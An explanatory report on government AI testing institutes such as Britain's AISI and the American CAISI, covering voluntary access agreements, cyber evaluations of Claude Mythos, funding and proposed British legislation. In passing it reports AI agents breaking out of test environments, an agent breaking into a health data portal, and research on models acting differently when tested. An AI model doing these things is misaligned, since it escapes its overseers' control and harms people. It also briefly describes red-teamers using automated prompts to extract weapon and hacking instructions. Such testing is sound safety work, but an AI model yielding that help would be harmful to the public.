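# Does government AI evaluation require heavy regulation or harm competitiveness?

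## What a government AI evaluation body is, and what is disputed

A government AI evaluation body is a public institute that tests advanced artificial intelligence systems, mainly to learn whether they could help someone do serious harm and whether their safeguards hold. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed within months, and several other governments have since set up similar bodies. The early institutes had no legal power over the companies whose products they tested. Politicians, companies and analysts disagree about whether testing can work without such power or needs heavy regulation behind it. They also disagree about whether testing will slow a country's AI industry or strengthen it.

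### What the institutes test

An AI model is trained software that turns a request into text, code or, increasingly, a series of actions on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Governments agreed on roughly this definition at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes their declaration, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day, along with narrower systems whose abilities are as dangerous. A model that met this definition in 2023 no longer does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the few companies that build frontier models. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, while others keep the parameters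 on their own servers and sell access.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), British officials listed misuse first, asking whether a model makes it meaningfully easier for an attacker to break into computers or to work with dangerous biology or chemistry. Testers would also attack the safeguards, by hand and with automated tools, to see whether a determined user could get past them. They would look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, and study wider effects on society, such as manipulation and bias.

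Some evaluations are like exams, with questions and marked answers. In others, testers give the model tools and a job and watch what it does. In early 2025, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that simulated jobs reveal more than exams, because models already know a great deal and it is less clear what they can reliably do. The findings can be specific. For example, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

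The British officials conceded at the outset that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities and that testers sometimes underestimate a system. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that a model poses no danger.

### Institute, regulator, licensing authority

A testing institute tests AI systems and reports the results. A regulator enforces binding rules and can penalise companies that break them. A licensing authority has even more power, because a product stays off the market until officials approve it, as with a new medicine.

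The British government meant its institute to be only a testing body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The US AI Safety Institute had a similarly limited role. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the staff kept having to explain that "we are not a safety certification agency". They ran a narrow range of tests for a few severe risks, and those tests did not establish whether a model was fit for ordinary use.

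The European Union's AI Office both regulates the AI market and evaluates general-purpose models, so Araujo and colleagues treat it as a different kind of institution from the British, American and Japanese ones. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee instead proposed in 2026 that AISI should supply technical evidence, ministers should decide what risks society accepts, and a new regulator should enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under that plan, companies could not refuse a test, but the testers would not become regulators. Whether testing needs legal backing is therefore a separate question from whether the testers should hold legal powers.

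### Origins and changes of name

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Ministers wanted someone other than the developers to check the work, and promised in the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Officials also argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

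By Reich's account, the Biden administration persuaded the heads of leading AI companies in the spring and summer of 2023 to let the government test new models before release. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced at the Bletchley summit that the United States would create an institute to design and run those tests. Congress never authorised or funded the institute, and the Commerce Department paid for it out of what Reich called "couch change". Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave", which they described as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

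The British and American institutes have since been renamed. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech, though he said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because President Trump had told federal agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies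 to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

How much lay behind the renaming is itself in dispute. Carvao (2025) read the American change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. Reich, speaking a few months earlier about the British change, saw little more than branding. The American task lists give each of them something. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also took on the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and of securing American dominance of international standards. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost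 word for word the same, with "SI" where "AI" used to stand. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency that houses the centre.)

### Four levels of obligation

People who argue about AI "regulation" often have different duties in mind, so it helps to sort those duties by what a developer must do.

1. **Voluntary testing.** The developer gives an institute access under an agreement that it was free to decline. CAISI made agreements of this type with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests both before and after release, as reported in CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

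2. **Duties to publish or report.** The law obliges a company to disclose something, but no official has to examine the model. Colorado's SB 205, as Hyperdimensional described it in early 2025, mainly required businesses that adopt AI to write long reports to the government on how they had tried to prevent harm.

3. **Compulsory access or testing.** The developer must open the model to testers whether it wants to or not. The Commons business committee proposed this for designated high-risk systems, whose developers would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access".

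4. **Government approval before release.** The developer may not release the model until officials agree. The committee's proposed regulator, with power to delay or prohibit deployment, comes close. The two are still not identical: where officials can only forbid a release, their silence lets it go ahead, and where they must approve it, their silence holds it back.

"Heavy regulation" here means level 4, or level 3 when it applies to many developers. Others use such terms more loosely. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" but did not specify which rules he meant.

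### Three meanings of competitiveness

"Competitiveness" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the pace at which a country's own AI developers build and release models. A House of Lords committee had this meaning in mind in 2024 when it warned that the government's narrow focus on safety could stifle domestic innovation in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Tech Monitor noted that the warning surprised industry observers because they thought of Britain as a light regulator.

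Competitiveness can also mean growth and the use of AI across the whole economy, in hospitals, banks and small firms that will never train a model. The Commons business committee was counting this kind of gain when it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure covers AI as a whole, and the share due to testing, if any, is unknown.

The last sense of competitiveness is a country's share of global AI business and influence: whose products foreigners buy, whose technical standards they follow, and whose firms check AI systems. Slides in NIST (2026) list CAISI's aims, which cover several of these senses. Its staff were to support AI adoption at home, encourage adoption of American AI abroad, and track competition with China.

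A country can be competitive in one sense but not in another. For example, a country with hardly any frontier developers may still use AI widely, or sell inspection services to countries that have them.

### The four claims

**Evaluation needs heavy regulation to work.** Two British parliamentary committees made versions of this case in 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that developers work with AISI voluntarily, so, as ITPro reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, regulators cannot require testing before release or block a release whose risks they find unacceptable. The business committee added that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The strongest version of the argument is that a developer can withhold the model most worth testing, and that warnings don't protect people unless someone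 has the power to act on them.

British ministers have defended the voluntary route. In January 2026 one told Parliament that close collaboration with AI labs had let AISI test more than 30 models, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Reich suggested that this approach might last because a company that admits government testers can truthfully say that it does not grade its own work, and may be better placed if someone later sues. Some supporters of the institutes take a middle position. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for a much larger CAISI, built on its voluntary agreements, and asks the White House to study whether it might also need legal powers over access to models.

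**Evaluation leads to heavy regulation.** Few people state this outright, though Lutnick's complaint that national security was used as a cover for regulation comes close. The argument is that testing gives a government experts and evidence of danger, and that once officials know a model is dangerous, they will find it hard to defend leaving it alone. Ball, who supported the American institute, wrote that its lack of regulatory powers removed most of his worries about this, "though not all". The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, recommended that AISI become an independent technical body and stay out of regulation permanently.

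Both sides can cite the British record. In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and give AISI a basis in statute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). When the human rights committee reported in September 2026, AISI still had no statutory power. Two months later Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international guardrails, citing AISI's assessment that AI might outpace human control, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

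**Evaluation slows developers or growth.** The Trump administration, which treats beating China in AI as a national priority, has pressed this objection hardest against guardrails in general. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His officials nonetheless kept CAISSI and its tests, so they object more to binding limits than to measurement. The strongest argument for the claim is that if a few months' lead decides who dominates the technology, every week that engineers spend preparing for inspectors, or that a finished model waits, helps a rival without those delays. On growth, Ball cited an estimate that European compliance paperwork adds 5 to 17 per cent to what a company spends on using AI, but that cost comes from reporting duties, not from tests of frontier models.

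British governments of both main parties have said that evaluation strengthens a country's position. In 2023 the Conservatives expected AISI to make Britain a "global hub" for safety research and to encourage adoption of AI. In 2025 Labour promised that it would raise public confidence and so drive growth. The business committee's members see British expertise in testing as the basis for an export industry in AI assurance, which involves testing, auditing and certifying AI systems for those who build, buy or insure them. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists memo compares safety benchmarks with NIST's encryption standards, which a whole industry could rely on. The memo also argues that one catastrophe could damage AI as the Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged nuclear power, and that preventing such an accident lets a country keep its industry.

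These claims are separate, and people combine them in different ways. Ball expects testing to speed up adoption without any regulatory powers. The Commons business committee also expects economic gains, but thinks they depend on a regulator. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the human rights committee wants a new law and a new regulator, and maintains that neither should compromise growth.

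An answer to one of these questions also doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer to the others. Voluntary testing could work very well and lead to heavy regulation because its findings frightened ministers. It could also prove too weak without legal powers that Parliament or Congress then never grants. A licensing regime might slow developers but still help the rest of the economy. For example, a hospital manager who trusts the test results may buy a system this year that she would otherwise have put off buying, even if the tests delayed its release by a month.

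## How voluntary testing works, and what law sits beside it in each country

In a voluntary evaluation, a developer agrees to give an institute access to a model. The institute's staff test the model and report their findings privately to the developer, which decides what to fix. Sometimes the institute also publishes a summary. No law compels the developer to do any of this, so the evaluation's value depends on what the developer agrees to share and how seriously it takes the results.

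### The agreement

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes such memoranda as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. It would also research with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

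These arrangements survived a change of president. The Biden administration had presented them as an extension of its executive order on AI and of companies' earlier promises to the White House. The Trump administration renegotiated them to fit its own AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 the renamed institute, CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

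The new name and emphasis on national security changed little in the procedure. CAISI still tested models before release, and developers still used the findings to make voluntary improvements. An administration that dislikes AI regulation expanded this arrangement, which suggests that testing can make sense even when it isn't the first stage of a regulatory programme.

CAISI says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible so that its staff can keep up with the technology. The drawback is that NIST's announcement does not specify how long before release a developer must deliver a model, or what happens if it delivers one late.

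Britain has similar arrangements. According to its science department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Access to the model

The developer of a commercial chatbot trains it to refuse dangerous requests and may add separate filters that block suspicious questions or answers. A tester who has only this finished product can learn how hard these safeguards are to get past. But if the safeguards hold, the tester learns little about what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them.

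NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers check directly whether a model can plan a cyberattack, without first spending days getting around its safeguards. They also need to test the finished product, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to the public than a weaker model with none.

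Some tests also need secrecy, because a tester judging whether a model gives useful help with a weapon has to know the right answer, which may be classified. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other parts of the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. Under NIST's current task list, CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations. It works on others with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, so much of the most sensitive testing presumably happens in those departments and agencies.

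It is less clear how much testers learn about how a model was made. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. But The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both accounts could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Access to this information matters because AISI is also studying whether models can recognise a test and change their behaviour during it, which is harder to detect without seeing how the developer trained the model.

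### The tests

The New York Times article describes a session in which four AISI experts tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused ordinary requests. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Testing a model's safeguards in this way is known as red-teaming.

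The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview mostly tested capability. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not make it public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's methods and results.

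The first tests were "capture the flag" challenges, a standard computer security exercise. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels, from tasks for people with some technical knowledge but no security training up to tasks for experts. On the two harder levels, it gave the model five runs at each task and let it process up to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text in which a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, while no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

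A challenge like this tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company involves dozens of connected steps. AISI had therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

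By a standard statistical calculation, three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. So the test showed that the model could carry out the whole attack, but not how reliably.

The result could overstate or understate the danger. The simulated network had no human defenders and lacked some protective software that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and an attacker with more money could let it run for longer.

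Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a computer system that runs industrial equipment. AISI warned against taking much comfort from this, since the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly faced the industrial part. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A reassuring result may apply only to the version tested, so voluntary access has to be repeated to be of much use.

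### Findings and fixes

When testers find a problem, they tell the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that the companies try to fix it and then report back. This often takes more than one round, because a fix that blocks one attack may leave a similar one open.

The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described security improvements they had made after joint work by CAISI and AISI, as reported in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said more broadly in a written answer in March 2026 that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities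 that developers then addressed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

These accounts are fairly good evidence that voluntary testing leads to real repairs. They all come from people with an interest in saying that the system works, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, and the accounts from both sides agree.

It is much weaker evidence that the repairs are sufficient. Narayan did not say how many vulnerabilities the developers left unfixed, which would be the most useful number to know. AISI has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including models from companies that had worked with it before. Fixing the vulnerabilities that testers find makes a model safer, but it does not show that they found them all.

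The developer makes the final decision. AISI can tell a company that a safeguard is weak, but the company may disagree, fix only part of the problem, or release the model on schedule anyway.

### What the public learns

AISI published its Mythos Preview results six days after Anthropic's announcement. The results could not have prevented a public release, because Anthropic had already decided against one, but they let outsiders check its claim that the model was too dangerous to sell. People may reasonably suspect a company of advertising when it says this about its own product. AISI confirmed that the model was a real step up from its predecessors and also stated the limits of the evidence.

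AISI also used the publication to tell organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs, since the model had proved able to exploit badly protected networks. This advice was useful even if Anthropic never released the model, because AISI expected other developers to build models with similar abilities.

Readers can overestimate what an institute found even when it reports its results carefully. CEPA, for example, wrote that AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". AISI had claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network.

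Most evaluations never lead to a detailed public report. The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, but CEPA praised AISI for publishing its methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source platform. These accounts are easier to reconcile because Inspect is software that other researchers can download to run evaluations, and AISI can make it public without revealing what it found in a particular model.

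There are good reasons for the secrecy. A detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would show others how to do it, and The New York Times itself agreed not to name the chatbot in the anthrax test. A company might also hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if its competitors could read about it the following week. But the secrecy makes the institutes hard to judge. Outsiders can examine the Mythos Preview test in some detail, but for most other tests they have only a total and an official's word.

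### Why companies agree

A developer gets free help from specialists, some of whom know things its own staff cannot. A biologist who has worked on weapons defence, for example, may recognise a dangerous answer the company would have passed as harmless. The developer also learns about a flaw before criminals or journalists find it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has called testing by third parties "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

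Government officials can learn what a model can do while there is still time to prepare. They can also compare several companies' products using the same tests, which no single developer can do.

Companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter regulation. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted a growing push to regulate AI's catastrophic risks, including a controversial bill in California. That push was probably part of the motive, but it cannot be all of it. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later, and the new president was hostile to AI regulation, yet the two companies kept working with the institute and three more joined. But by the time those three signed, the Trump administration was itself considering rules for vetting models, so the pressure had returned.

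A British government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Its staff's experience helps to explain that respect. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that it succeeded because it had political support, money, freedom to operate and talented people from early on.

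People who come from the companies may also be too sympathetic to them. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality. AISI has taken some precautions, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined. The deeper problem is that an institute that depends on companies' invitations has a reason not to annoy them. Because so much of its work is private, it would be hard to tell if it had started to hold back.

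American companies may also feel some pressure to take part in voluntary testing. In June 2026 the commerce secretary used export control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, according to *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026). The same month President Trump ordered a federal review of advanced models before release, in which companies were understood to be taking part voluntarily, according to *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Khaleej Times, 2026). A company that knows the government can cut off its product has an extra reason to cooperate with government testers, even if its agreement doesn't oblige it to. The British government has no such power to support its testers, and they lost access to new American models for a time in autumn 2026 when the White House asked companies to withhold them, according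 to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

### What an institute costs

Official and press accounts put AISI's funding at £66 million, £100 million, £240 million or £360 million, but these figures mostly measure different things. In October 2026 the government added £120 million.

The £100 million figure is the oldest and is now out of date. It dates from the institute's beginnings in 2023, and Araujo and colleagues listed it as funding until 2030. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, the government allotted AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. At that rate £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so the two figures are probably the same money, stated as a total and as a yearly amount. Mint mentions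 them side by side, and a reader might add them together by mistake.

The New York Times wrote in spring 2026 that the government had backed AISI with £360 million. This looks like a total since the institute began, although the original £100 million and the later £240 million add up to only £340 million. The government announced the new £120 million months after the article appeared, so it is a coincidence that this and the £240 million add up to exactly £360 million.

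The Treasury announced the extra £120 million on 24 October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), and the Budget followed on 28 October (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum among the Budget's measures. The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to cover. If AISI spends it evenly over three years, its annual budget will rise from £66 million to about £106 million. Over four years, the annual budget would be about £96 million.

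The American institute, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly what it had in 2024. AISI's £66 million is almost nine times as much, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. This comparison slightly understates American resources, because staff from other agencies take part in CAISI's evaluations and their salaries presumably come from elsewhere. It also leaves out one of AISI's main advantages, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

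techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". The industry would be unlikely to lobby for AISI's budget if it saw the institute as a first step towards heavy regulation. But companies may like AISI precisely because it has no power over them, and techUK might stop supporting it if a law gave it that power.

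### Institutes and AI law compared

If a testing institute required heavy regulation, countries with institutes would also have strict AI laws. The table compares nine jurisdictions. The British and American budgets are recent. The others come from Araujo and colleagues and date from 2024 or earlier, and some are one-off sums to set up an institute. For the six jurisdictions from Japan down, the last column gives the position at the end of 2025.

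| Jurisdiction | Institute | Budget and staff | Its own power over developers | Binding AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (2023) | £66m a year before the 2026 Budget; over 100 technical staff | None | No statute on frontier AI |
| United States | CAISSI, formerly CAISI (2023) | About $10m in 2026; about a dozen staff in 2024 | None | No general federal statute; some state laws |
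| European Union | AI Office (2024) | €46.5m to set up | Enforces the AI Act | AI Act (2024) |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (2024) | Unclear in 2024 | None | AI Promotion Act (2025), without penalties |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute (2024) | No reliable figure | None | AI Basic Act, passed in 2024 and in force from January 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, the national AI safety institute since 2024 | $37m to set up, in 2022 | None | No general AI statute |
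| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | C$50m in total | None | No general AI statute |
| India | AI Safety Institute (2025) | No reliable figure | None | No general AI statute |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute (2026) | No reliable figure | None | No general AI statute |

Government AI evaluation does not generally require heavy regulation. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and no law on frontier AI. Singapore, Canada, India and Australia have also set up institutes, or decided to, without a general AI statute. The European Union is the only jurisdiction where the body that evaluates models also enforces a comprehensive AI law.

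A government doesn't need new legislation to hire scientists and invite companies to talk to them. AISI was a directorate of the science department until 2026, when ministers moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office in a general reorganisation set out in a *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Creating an institute without legislation also has a drawback, because a minister can shrink or close it without asking Parliament.

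The entries in the last column also differ widely. Japan's law mainly promotes the development and use of AI. South Korea's imposes duties on some developers and users, but does not require official approval before every new model is released. Even the EU's AI Act does not require a company to get a general licence before releasing a frontier model. A country can therefore have an institute and a binding AI law without having heavy regulation, in the sense of required approval before release.

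The table is less useful for judging how well the institutes work. It counts a body with more than 100 technical staff and early access to unreleased models the same as one that mostly does research. Several of the institutes may have examined few frontier models or none, and the existence of a small institute without legal powers is not evidence that voluntary testing is adequate. The nine cases are also not independent. Baroness Lloyd, a British minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that other countries had created institutes "in UK AISI's image", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If governments copied an institute without powers because it was the available example, the fact that so many institutes lack powers is weaker evidence about what testing needs.

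The table also does not rule out that institutes lead to heavy regulation later. Checking this requires looking at the order of events, which varies by country. The EU began designing its AI law in 2021 and opened the AI Office in 2024 to help carry it out, so the institute was a result of the law. Japan's law came more than a year after its institute, but it was light. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, a month after its institute opened, which is too soon for the institute's findings to have influenced it much.

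The process may be unfinished in Britain and the United States. The EU took about three years to pass its law after proposing it. The British and American institutes are only about three years old, and the models that have alarmed ministers most, such as Mythos Preview, arrived in 2026.

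## Where voluntary access fails, and what law would add

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it limited the model to approved partners and did not let AISI test it first. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had no legal right to object. The dispute that followed is the clearest example so far of voluntary access failing, though a British law might not have prevented it.

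### The dispute over British access

In September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee about AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, AISI told the committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, which would mean Anthropic had not singled out British testers. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

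On 24 September, Politico reported a wider restriction, in which the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that can find unknown security flaws, because the first government to use it can start repairing its own networks, but Britain has the same reason to want the model early.

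On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the restriction may have lasted longer. If the restriction was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, it was already in force on 1 September, almost six weeks before the reversal.

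Officials have confirmed only part of this on the record. AISI acknowledged not having Mythos 5.1, and Narayan confirmed that testing of the newest models was under way in October. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that an unnamed British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1.

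The link between the White House's request and Mythos 5.1 is also an inference. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request when it withheld the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) instead reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month, so the number of models that AISI missed is also uncertain.

AISI had trouble with access before the White House intervened. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI could not get some models before release, even though developers had agreed at Bletchley to provide them. A voluntary arrangement can therefore fail because a developer changes its mind or because a government with power over the developer pressures it. A British law might deal with the developer's reluctance, but it would do much less about pressure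 from another government.

Narayan was cautious about how long the restored access would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### What the Commons committee proposed

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs praised AISI's work but concluded that Britain could not rely on companies' goodwill. A developer can keep an unreleased model from the testers, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when the government thinks its model is unsafe and it disagrees.

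Mythos 5.1 is an obvious example of the access problem. An Australian case illustrates the disclosure problem. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, broke into a government health data portal, and Australian officials did not tell the public until late September. A British institute would have no right to be told about such an incident. Disagreements over safety are harder to illustrate because AISI gives most of its findings to developers in private.

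The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards. Several are about information, such as the lack of powers to access models, have companies' safety claims checked independently, or make companies report incidents. Others are about control, since nobody in Britain can halt an unsafe deployment or insist on stronger safeguards before a company releases a model it cannot recall. The first gap on the list is more basic. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, so even a tester with perfect access could not say that a model had failed.

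To close these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, this regulator could do the following:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit deployment
- suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

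Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This would address a weakness of one-off tests, which can go out of date quickly, as AISI's results for Mythos Preview did within a month.

The power to pause training goes further than most proposals for testing. A regulator that can act only when a company releases a model cannot regulate how the company uses it internally. Several of the incidents that alarmed the committee happened during testing, when agents broke out of their test environments, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late.

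In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had proposed a broader regulator, a single oversight body for the whole AI supply chain with codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions, ITPro reported. The rules would be lighter for low-risk systems. Both committees want a regulator with legal powers, but the human rights committee's would also have to deal with issues such as profiling and biometric data, which have little to do with testing frontier models.

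### Why the tester would not be the enforcer

The business committee would leave AISI as a source of evidence for ministers and the new regulator rather than ask Parliament to give AISI legal powers.

One reason for this division is that a test result does not determine what to do about it. AISI can establish that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. Whether that makes the model too dangerous to sell depends on its benefits, who would have access, and how much risk the public will tolerate. The scientists who ran the test have no special authority to make these political judgements.

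Separation also helps testers stay impartial. If AISI approved a model and later found a serious flaw in it, its staff would have to admit that they had been wrong to approve it. An institute that never approves models avoids this problem and can spend its time on research, while the regulator deals with appeals, legal notices and companies' lawyers.

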